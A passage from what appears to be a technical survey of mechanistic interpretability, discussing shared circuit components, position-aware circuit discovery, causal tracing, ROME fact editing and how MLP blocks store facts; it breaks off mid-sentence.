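Li and Subramani raise an objection to their own argument. A model might learn general operations, such as finding a relevant item and copying it, and use them for many tasks. We would then expect a model that generalises well to have components that support every task, and the shared part of the circuits would be worth studying for its own sake.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them heads. From the end of the prompt, head 4.10 sent 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, the usual sign that a head has nothing to copy. Head 15.18 mostly attended to the body of the prompt, where it attended most to the digits in Addition, the truth values in Boolean Logic and the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divided its attention between the marker and the body, and attended to the answer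 labels in multiple-choice questions.

Head 15.18 could have one broad function, such as attending to whatever the task is about, or separate functions for digits, truth values and names. Its attention pattern is consistent with both. The 14 blocks are even harder to interpret, and Li and Subramani did not analyse them.

Researchers would have to look inside a component to tell whether two tasks use the same operation in it or different ones. If they use the same operation, removing the same directions or neurons should harm both tasks. If they use different operations, it should be possible to remove what one task needs and leave the other mostly intact. An explanation based on a shared operation should also predict what happens when researchers intervene on the second task, as Merullo and colleagues' account of IOI did for Colored Objects.

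The neuron results provide some of this evidence for MLP blocks. Circuits for different tasks share many blocks but few neurons, with an overlap of at most 0.19 for every pair except the two sets of science questions. Ablating one task's recurring neurons also harms that task much more than the others. Both findings suggest that tasks often use different parts of the same block. However, the low overlap is weak evidence by itself because even two examples of the same task share few neurons. The neuron circuits also provide no evidence about heads, so whether heads like 15.18 are general or mixed remains open.

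A third possibility is that a component is necessary for every task but does not help explain any of them. For example, an MLP block might turn tokens into a usable representation. Removing it would harm both tasks, perhaps through the same neurons, but this would only show that both tasks involve reading text. Researchers therefore also need to test the effect of removing the component on tasks that should not use the proposed operation.

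### Different graphs for the same mechanism

Low overlap between two circuits is not reliable evidence that they work differently, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple copying task and varied only how common the words were. Each sequence contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, after which the model had to predict the target.

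One study ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It used words from four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three independent sets of sequences for each, giving 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands, with Jaccard overlap 0.013 to 0.032 higher. This could mean that the models process common and rare words differently.

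Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found for only one band help that band most. They added those edges to the ones found in all five conditions and compared the gains across bands. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, they helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the edges found in three or more conditions were enough to make up at least 99% of the performance difference between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuit.

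The researchers also replaced the residual vector at the final position with one from a sequence in a different band. In the same four models, the output then followed the source sequence at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both sequences came from the same band. The different graphs therefore seem to describe much the same computation.

Redundancy can explain this. As with the three heads that each supply 1.0, ACDC has to keep one of several sufficient routes, and small differences between inputs can affect which one it keeps. The variation between repeated runs supports this explanation. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet a circuit from one run worked just as well on the data from another.

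To check that their test would not always find "the same mechanism", Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for the table. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this different.

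The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 72% accurate on the rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement, band-specific edges again transferred well, but the size difference and the direction of the asymmetry were inconsistent. They did not test for differences between features inside a component, so the same heads could still use different features for common and rare words.

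The study also shows that a list of heads without specified edges can appear to explain a behaviour because the test restores connections outside the proposed circuit. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each chosen component. When Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model was 85 points higher than when they kept only those edges.

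### Moving a computation to another prompt

A stricter test of a head's supposed job is to move its activation into a prompt that calls for a different task. If a head represents "add these times", its activation from an addition prompt should make the model add when the new prompt asks it to subtract. Quirke (2026) tried this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* with heads that had passed three tests that are more common. Ablating the heads hurt performance on one type of problem more than on others, a simple classifier could read task information from their activations, and restoring their normal activations repaired most of the damage.

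The experiments tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. In Qwen, ablating five heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer to time problems by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest reduction on any other type of problem was 0.486 nats. Restoring the activation of the most important of these heads, head 0.0, over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

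Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which by itself would look like a successful transfer. But when the source prompt required the same computation as the target, the corresponding rise was even larger, at 1.338. The head had therefore moved general information about the source prompt instead of the instruction to add. Other heads had almost no effect, or the opposite of the expected one:

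| Model and problem | Head | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 (same-computation control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

None of the heads tested transferred a computation cleanly. The three common tests can still be valid, because each measures something narrower than transfer. A head can be necessary because it tracks the numbers in a prompt, and a classifier may be able to read the operation from the head's activation even if later components never use that information.

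The negative results are also limited. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. A vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but only on prompts that left the task unclear. It failed on prompts with an explicit instruction to do the opposite, which is the kind used in the head experiments. Hu and colleagues also used a prompt with no competing examples when they transferred "add $k$" in Llama. The heads might therefore carry a reusable computation that an explicit instruction overrides.

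Moving a whole head is also a poor test if the head serves several functions, because the patch moves all its features at once. Features for the numbers or the format could hide the effect of a feature for the operation. Quirke tested a smaller unit in one Qwen head, a group of singular directions that carried information about choosing an item from an ordered list. Injecting them raised the log-probability of the source answer by 0.222. But the model's preferred answer did not change on the prompts designed to be easiest to switch, and the log-probability moved about as much in controls with the same answer.

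## Token positions as part of the unit

Researchers can divide a component by token position as well as by feature or direction. A head or MLP block runs at every token of a prompt, using the same weights on a different input each time and writing a separate output to the residual stream. Many automated methods merge these runs into one node, so a head that matters only at the last token is included in the circuit at every token.

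Researchers who trace circuits by hand usually treat a head separately at each token position. Each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, for example, belongs to it at only one position, according to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). ACDC instead keeps or removes each edge for all tokens at once. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions to save time, though their method does not require it, and they report a case where merging hid a head's two roles. An earlier manual study of how a small model completes Python documentation had found that head 1.4 does two different jobs at different tokens. ACDC's graph did not distinguish these jobs at any level of detail that Conmy and colleagues tried.

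### Cancellation and overestimation

A merged graph has one score for each edge, usually the sum of the edge's scores at all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that this summing can cause.

The first is cancellation. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −4 at another totals 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.3 at each of ten positions and totals 3. A small circuit may therefore leave out the edge with strong effects and keep the weak one.

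Adding up scores across positions can also overestimate an edge's importance. An edge that scores 0.6 at each of ten positions gets a total of 6 and ranks above an edge that scores 5 at one position and 0 elsewhere. But a circuit has to include ten position-specific edges to get the 6, compared with one to get the 5.

Both totals are reasonable estimates of the effect of removing the edge everywhere. Removing the edge that scores +5 and −4 at different positions should change the metric by about 1, but that doesn't mean the edge has little effect at individual positions.

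To measure how often the errors matter, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI using different methods. To test for cancellation, they compared a ranking by the sum of absolute scores, in which nothing can cancel, with one that first adds the signed scores across positions. To test for overestimation, they compared the ranking by the sum of absolute scores with one by the largest absolute score at any single position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three different subsets of the data.

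| Error | Share of top 1% that differs | Control | Share of top 10% that differs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 17.1% | 3.9% | 12.1% | 2.3% |
| Overestimation | 17.5% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

If the merged graph has 32,491 edges, the top 1% contains about 325, and about 56 of those differ in each comparison. The disagreement is greatest among the highest-ranked edges, which a small circuit would keep. The ranking therefore depends on how researchers merge positions, but these figures don't measure which ranking gives better circuits.

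Merging positions can also make two circuits look more alike than they are. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common words were largely interchangeable, but their tests kept each edge at every position. The circuits would therefore have seemed to transfer even if rare words used an edge at one position and common words used it at another. To check for this, the researchers compared how the attribution scores of shared edges were distributed over positions. The distributions differed more between frequency bands than between repeated runs, by 0.002 to 0.006 in cosine similarity. Such a small difference is unlikely to overturn their conclusion, although they say the check does not replace a search that keeps positions separate.

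### Scoring edges between positions

Haklay and colleagues propose position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which gives every component a separate node at each token. It scores edges within one position with the attribution formula that Syed and colleagues used. That formula doesn't cover edges between positions, because a component reads only the residual stream at its own token, and information moves between tokens only inside attention heads.

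PEAP therefore adds crossing edges, which connect a head at position $t'$ to the same head at a later position $t$. There are three for each pair of positions, for the value, the key and the query. To score one, PEAP replaces the corresponding vector with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output at $t$, and multiplies the change by a gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = \big(z^*_{h,t} - z_{h,t}\big)^\top \nabla_{z_{h,t}} M(x)$$

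Here $z_{h,t}$ is the output of head $h$ at position $t$, and $z^*_{h,t}$ is its output after the replacement.

For example, suppose a head outputs a single number, the gradient is 0.5, and the head divides its attention equally between two tokens with values 4 and 0. Its normal output is then 2.

1. To score the value edge from the first token, PEAP might replace the 4 with a corrupted value of 0. The output falls to 0, so the edge scores $(0 - 2) \times 0.5 = -1$.
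2. To score the key edge, PEAP changes the first token's key. If this lowers that token's attention score by $\ln 3$, its share of the attention falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The output becomes 1, and the edge scores −0.5.
3. To score the query edge, PEAP uses the corrupted query only for the head's attention score on the first token. If that score again falls by $\ln 3$, the edge also scores −0.5.

Because PEAP recalculates the softmax, it gives credit for changing where a head attends, which RelP and attribution graphs do not. However, each query edge describes changing the query for one attended token alone, which cannot happen in the model because a head uses the same query for every token it might attend to. In the example, a corrupted query that lowered both attention scores by $\ln 3$ would leave the attention pattern unchanged, but the two query edges would still score −0.5 and +0.5.

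To build a circuit, PEAP starts from the logits at the last position. It repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, PEAP removes any nodes that have no path from the embeddings.

Keeping positions separate makes the graph much larger. For IOI, it averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small, 18 times as many as the merged graph, and has about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Gradient-based methods can still handle graphs of this size, but ACDC would be very slow.

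Long prompts are harder because the number of edges that cross between positions grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the number within positions grows in proportion to it. In GPT-2 small, crossing edges make up about a tenth of the graph on a 16-token prompt and outnumber the rest beyond roughly 150 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, there would be about 216 million crossing edges and 32 million within positions.

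### How much smaller the circuits become

Haklay and colleagues measured their circuits' faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task metric divided by the full model's score, and hard faithfulness is how often the two predict the same token. They plot both measures against the number of edges but give no single figure for the gain at equal size. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits had "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" than merged circuits that were about as faithful. The position-aware circuits also reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI in both models, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

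Part of this reduction in circuit size may come from how edges are counted. A merged circuit keeps each edge at every position, so on a 16-token prompt, including one edge adds about 16 to the total. If only one of those is useful, separating positions makes the circuit about 16 times smaller even when both methods choose the same components. This is still a real improvement, because the other 15 edges are not part of the explanation, but it comes from describing where a component acts and doesn't require finding different components.

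The bias test shows why circuits of more than one size need checking against the full model. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to identify who "she" is. Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which Llama gave the stereotyped wrong answer, here the nurse. Some small circuits favoured the right answer, while larger ones favoured the stereotyped answer, as the full model did. The effect was strongest when the circuits treated token positions separately. The researchers suggest that the circuits contain components that support both answers, so the balance between them changes as the circuit grows.

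Separating positions also leaves circuits dependent on the search method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared PEAP with a related gradient-based method and with ACDC in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The three methods shared only 6 to 10 of their top 200 edges. The comparison used just ten pairs of prompts because ACDC is slow.

### Aligning prompts of different lengths

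Finding a circuit for a task requires combining scores from many prompts, which is easy only if each token position plays the same role in all of them. Greater-Than prompts meet this condition because they all come from one template and have the same number of tokens. In most datasets, the fifth token might be a name in one prompt and a verb in another.

Haklay and colleagues deal with this by using schemas. A schema divides every prompt into the same labelled spans of consecutive tokens, which may differ in length. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is one span, and in another prompt "Black Plague" can fill the same span. The graph for the whole dataset then has one position per span. If $f_x(e)$ is the set of edges in prompt $x$ that correspond to edge $e$ in this graph, the score of $e$ is

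$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

The inner sum keeps the signs of the scores, so positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span. For instance, the IOI schema puts "gave a drink" in one span. An edge that scored +5 at "gave" and −4 at "drink" would again get a total of 1.

The choice of spans therefore matters. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas and apply them to the prompts. For Greater-Than, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When the researchers told it which tokens most influenced the output of the model being studied, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. The circuits from the single-span schema were less faithful at small sizes but did better at larger ones. Overall, schemas that used this information gave circuits about as faithful as those from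 human schemas.

The automatic procedure was not fully reliable. For one IOI dataset in GPT-2 small, three runs without the extra information produced valid divisions for 48%, 92% and 89% of prompts, and the researchers used the best run. A division is valid if its spans cover the prompt in the right order, so even a valid division may not match the model's own computation.

Schemas also require every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. The correct answer is the first name in some IOI prompts and the second in others, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two datasets with separate circuits. They could have pooled the datasets by putting both names in one span, but that would have merged positions a model must distinguish to do the task. Ordinary text is a greater problem because two paragraphs from different books have no common set of spans. Schemas therefore work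 for circuits built from task prompts, but not for studying everything a head does across varied text.

Relative position may be easier to use there. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with selective state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. Each layer also has a short convolution that combines the current token with a few preceding ones, and the researchers gave each offset its own edge. Their graph merged absolute positions, but it still reproduced an earlier finding that layer 39 shifts names to the next position. In a transformer, researchers could group crossing edges by distance, which would separate a previous-token head's usual behaviour from its longer-range attention without aligning prompts. This would not help with heads like name movers, which attend to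 names at distances that vary between sentences.

### What separate positions cannot separate

Using a different node for a component at each token position separates the jobs it does at different tokens. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 could be a good example, because it tracks line length at newlines and links the parts of a year at the year's last digits. If a prompt contained both a newline and a year, the graph would have a node for each job. Researchers could then patch one node without disturbing the other, although the graph would not explain what either node does.

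Splitting a component by token position does not separate two features that it carries at the same token. If one helps the right answer and the other harms it, their effects still partly cancel in that token's score. Splitting by position also would not show whether the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on the repeated name or its location, since they would write either one at the same token. It also does not help when several heads share a function at one token or can replace each other there.

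Position also identifies where a component acts, which is not always where its information came from. At the last token of a prompt, the residual stream may contain information that attention heads copied from many earlier tokens. A large effect at the last token could therefore come from a computation the model did there or from one it finished several tokens earlier.

These limits concern what a node contains, so researchers can address some of them by combining position with a smaller unit. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron at each token, and Marks and colleagues did the same for dictionary features. Every neuron or feature then becomes a separate node at each token, which multiplies the number of nodes to score. Feature circuits with positions also need aligned prompts, and Haklay and colleagues point out that Marks and colleagues tested theirs only on templated data.

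*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco et al., 2026) combines position with directions inside heads. Its method, ACC++, uses a single run of the model to identify the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one particular token to another. On IOI, the circuits for individual prompts formed distinct clusters. Heads received different signals in different clusters, which corresponded to different ways of identifying the right name. When the task appeared in several languages, the model reused components, but the signals were often specific to one language. A graph of heads and positions alone could miss these differences, because different signals can cause the same head to attend between tokens in the same two roles.

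Position therefore supplements the other units rather than replacing them. Claims about where models store facts often combine position with another unit. For example, one well-known finding points to MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, but does not identify which neurons or features inside those blocks matter.

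## Where facts are stored: claims about MLP blocks and token positions

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model's weights must contain it in some form, learned in training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued that MLP blocks in the middle layers hold such facts and retrieve them at the last token of the subject's name. Their evidence came from causal tracing, an experiment on activations, and ROME, an experiment on weights. Later work has mostly confirmed that these blocks matter but has cast doubt on whether either experiment shows where the facts are stored.

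### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on one prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the probabilities for the Space Needle prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The probability falls to 0.001.
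3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but set a chosen activation back to its clean value, such as the output of an MLP block at "le". Everything after it runs as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored activation is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

For example, if restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.6, its indirect effect would be 0.599. Repeating the third run for every layer and token maps where clean activations restore the answer. Unlike circuits that merge positions, this map keeps each token separate.

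Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. GPT-2 XL is the largest version of GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers raised the corrupted-run probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

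However, the 6.6 points came from restoring MLP outputs in ten consecutive layers at once. Meng and colleagues did this because restoring one MLP output usually had a negligible effect, and they plotted each result near the middle of its window. The peak at layer 17 therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

The best place also varied between facts. Picking the best window for each prompt separately raised the average probability to 23.6%, close to the clean run. For some prompts, the decisive token was not the last token of the subject. The model seemed to retrieve the maker of Windows Media Player at "Windows", and the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters before it reached "Electric".

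### From restoring an answer to storing a fact

A restored activation might contain "Seattle", or it might only identify the subject as the Space Needle. The noise hides the prompt's subject, so restoring any activation that identifies it could let a later component supply the city. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) accurately describes the method as finding what is "sufficient to retrieve the correct output".

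A further experiment by Meng and colleagues partly addresses this problem. They restored the whole residual vector at the last subject token in one layer, but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in an early layer then lost most of its effect, while restoring it in a higher layer still worked. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. So the middle MLP blocks are needed to add something useful to the vector that it lacks in the early layers.

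From this they proposed that each middle MLP block reads a representation of the subject and adds some of what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that the model could store any fact equally well in any middle block.

The mechanism fits the results, but what the blocks add could still be a clearer representation of the subject instead of the city. Part of the difficulty is that "stored in this block" can mean four things:

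| Meaning | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Ablate the block and see whether the model loses the fact | The block may only help the model to recognise the name |
| Sufficient to restore | Put the block's clean output into a corrupted run | A later component may supply the fact |
| Editable | Change the block's weights and see whether the answer changes | The change may override a fact held elsewhere |
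| Encoded in the weights | Check whether the weights themselves turn the subject into the answer | The model may get the answer by another route |

A block can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. A block whose facts are duplicated elsewhere would be sufficient but not necessary. A block that joined "Space" to "Needle" might be necessary for every fact about the Space Needle without encoding any of them. Causal tracing tests the second meaning, while claims about storage usually concern the fourth.

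### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues moved from studying activations to editing weights with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by changing one matrix, the down-projection $W$ of an MLP block. This matrix turns the activations of the block's neurons into the block's output. ROME treats it as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. ROME edits the Space Needle's location to Paris as follows.

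1. Choose a key $k_*$ for the subject. This is the vector of neuron activations at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. Search for a value $v_*$. This is a block output that makes the model answer "Paris", subject to a penalty that keeps its continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. Change $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ but disturbs other keys as little as possible:

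$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ confirms that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, so the edit can avoid them. If $C$ were the identity, a key perpendicular to $k_*$ would keep its old output exactly. The output for a key of the same length as $k_*$, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it, would move by a tenth of the intended change.

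On 7,500 false statements from the CounterFact dataset, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer generalised nearly as well to paraphrases (87.9%), but the old answer remained more probable for related subjects only 40.4% of the time.

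Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those in the middle layers generalised best, peaking at layer 18. This matches the average trace, which they took as confirmation that the blocks found by tracing store the facts.

Successful editing with ROME is better evidence for the token position than for the layer. If any middle-layer MLP block could hold any fact, as conjectured, ROME should be able to write "Paris" into any of those blocks, wherever the model had stored "Seattle". This makes the layer hard to confirm by editing. The average tracing and editing results could also match even if tracing gave no guidance about individual facts.

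### Tracing hardly predicts where to edit

Hase and colleagues tested 652 individual CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP blocks in windows of five layers and took the largest effect at any token as the layer's tracing effect. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine layers, one at a time. If tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing works best there, edits should succeed more often at layers with a large tracing effect.

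Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. A regression using only the choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but editing those facts within that range still worked.

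The first of these results is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with a score based on paraphrases, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation and tracing explained another 2.4 percentage points.

They next changed the editing problem to make it more like tracing. For each version they compared four methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. With the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the versions were:

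| Editing problem | Goal | Most that tracing added to $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

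An $R^2$ of 1 would mean the regression explained all the variation in edit success. Tracing results improved the fit most for fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing, but even there they explained only about three percentage points more of the variation.

The result also held when they located facts by zeroing activations, used GPT-2 XL or another dataset, or traced only the last subject token. Facts might be so spread out that any edit would hit part of them, so they also checked the 74 of 652 cases where the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added only 0.002 for these facts.

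### Editing a fact away from its store

Tracing could still be right about where facts are stored despite this result. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. For example, suppose that five blocks each add 1.0 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit elsewhere that adds 8.0 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer but leaves all five contributions intact. ROME is well suited to overriding information in this way because it searches for an MLP output that makes the model produce the new answer. The same reasoning applies to fact erasure, since a model can stop producing "Spain" while still containing the fact.

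Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this flexibility would be surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, for the claim that layers can change places with little effect. But Hase and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both claims could be true if only nearby layers are interchangeable.

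In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe an edit that seems to override a stored fact rather than replace it. They projected GPT-2 XL's residual stream onto the vocabulary at each layer to see when an answer emerged. For "Elon Musk was born in", a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. If the edit had replaced one stored country with another, the new one should have emerged at about the same depth as the old. This is only one fact, but it shows how a successful edit can produce the right output through a different process from the one the model originally used.

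Other replies defend tracing more directly. Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, not where editing would best change it. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average. Their tests also covered only two models and short English prompts.

These replies defend tracing by conceding that editing cannot confirm it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) argues against using editing as evidence for localization in a different setting, truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. A standard method picks the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then shifts those activations to make the model more truthful. Shifting the activations of 16 random heads in the same way works much worse, which seems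 to show that the chosen heads are special.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both came close to training the whole model. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as training the whole model, though none of those five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. So the original difference came from a poor choice of edit, not from where the model stores truthfulness. The result may not fully carry over to single facts, because truthfulness is a general tendency that many parts of the model may be able to shift. But ROME also searches for the best value to insert, and a thorough enough search can produce a successful edit in a place where nothing was stored.

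### How stable the traced layer is

If tracing finds where a model keeps a fact, it should give roughly the same answer however the prompt words that fact. Benz and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 XL with a tool they had built for exploring edits:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
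| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

They give numbers for only these two facts. They say that other facts behaved similarly, but not how many, and that the variation needs deeper study. They also note that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model.

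Tracing was never precise to one layer, so the spread is less damaging than it might seem. With windows of ten, as Meng and colleagues used, peaks at 12, 16 and 20 would cover layers 8–17, 12–21 and 16–25, which all include layers 16 and 17. The size of the window can also move the peak. Hase and colleagues point out that with a window of ten, the value plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only five layers, because the window runs off the end of the model. The value at layer 5 comes from restoring ten, so peaks cluster there. The paraphrases are therefore evidence against using tracing to choose a single layer, but not against a broad middle region.

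Researchers still use tracing to choose a region. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 2B and chose layers 3 to 10 for editing. It also used windows of ten layers, but the model has only 26, so each full window covers more than a third of it.

The region depends on the model. *Moir* (2026) traced MLP layers in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Qwen3 had the most concentrated effects, Llama 3.1 the earliest and OLMo 2 the broadest. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found more agreement across four models, which included both masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens, and models that always predict the next token. All four had an early site at the last subject token, due mainly to MLP blocks, and a late site where the answer appears, due mainly to attention. Removing MLP outputs identified the same early site, so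 these blocks seem to be necessary as well as sufficient.

Researchers disagree most about whether the early site is always in MLP blocks. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in 17 models from several families. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP blocks had the largest effects at the last subject token, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers did.

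But when Choe and colleagues restored the Qwen models' activations and froze those attention layers at their corrupted values, the indirect effect hardly fell. They concluded that freezing had not suppressed attention enough. As a stronger test, they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. By this measure too, attention contributed more than MLP blocks in the Qwen models.

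Restoring and freezing would be expected to conflict if early attention were sufficient but not necessary, although the last test suggests that the model does rely on it. Neither finding shows that the attention weights store facts. At the last token of a name, an early attention layer can gather the earlier tokens, which the model must do before it can look up a fact. Restoring that layer's output would bring back the identity of the subject, and the MLP blocks could still hold the fact. Meng and colleagues had already seen stronger early attention in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. One explanation they gave was that models with fewer layers have to gather the name in only one or two layers.

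### Many facts in one set of weights

The fourth meaning concerns the weights. Nobody can yet read a fact off the weights of a large model, but researchers can build MLP blocks that store known facts and study how those blocks store them. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a fact as a link from a key vector $k_i$ to a value vector $v_i$. A block stores a set of facts if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other.

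The simplest such memory is one matrix, to which every fact contributes one term:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\, k_i^\top, \qquad W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

Reading out fact $j$ returns its value plus some interference from the others, which is small if the keys are nearly perpendicular.

Two neurons can store two facts jointly, with neither fact located in a single neuron. Suppose the neurons' activations are (1, 1) for the Space Needle and (1, −1) for the Eiffel Tower. The first neuron writes $v_{\text{Seattle}} + v_{\text{Paris}}$ and the second writes $v_{\text{Seattle}} - v_{\text{Paris}}$, each scaled by its activation. The outputs add up to $2v_{\text{Seattle}}$ for the Space Needle and $2v_{\text{Paris}}$ for the Eiffel Tower. Changing the stored city for the Space Needle would change what both neurons write, but the total output for the Eiffel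 Tower would stay the same.

Garcia and colleagues extend this to a gated MLP block. Its two input matrices are random and contain no facts, and each fact adds its own term to the output matrix. If the block has $m$ neurons, reads $d$ dimensions and stores $F$ facts whose keys and values point in all directions evenly, the right value beats every other by at least

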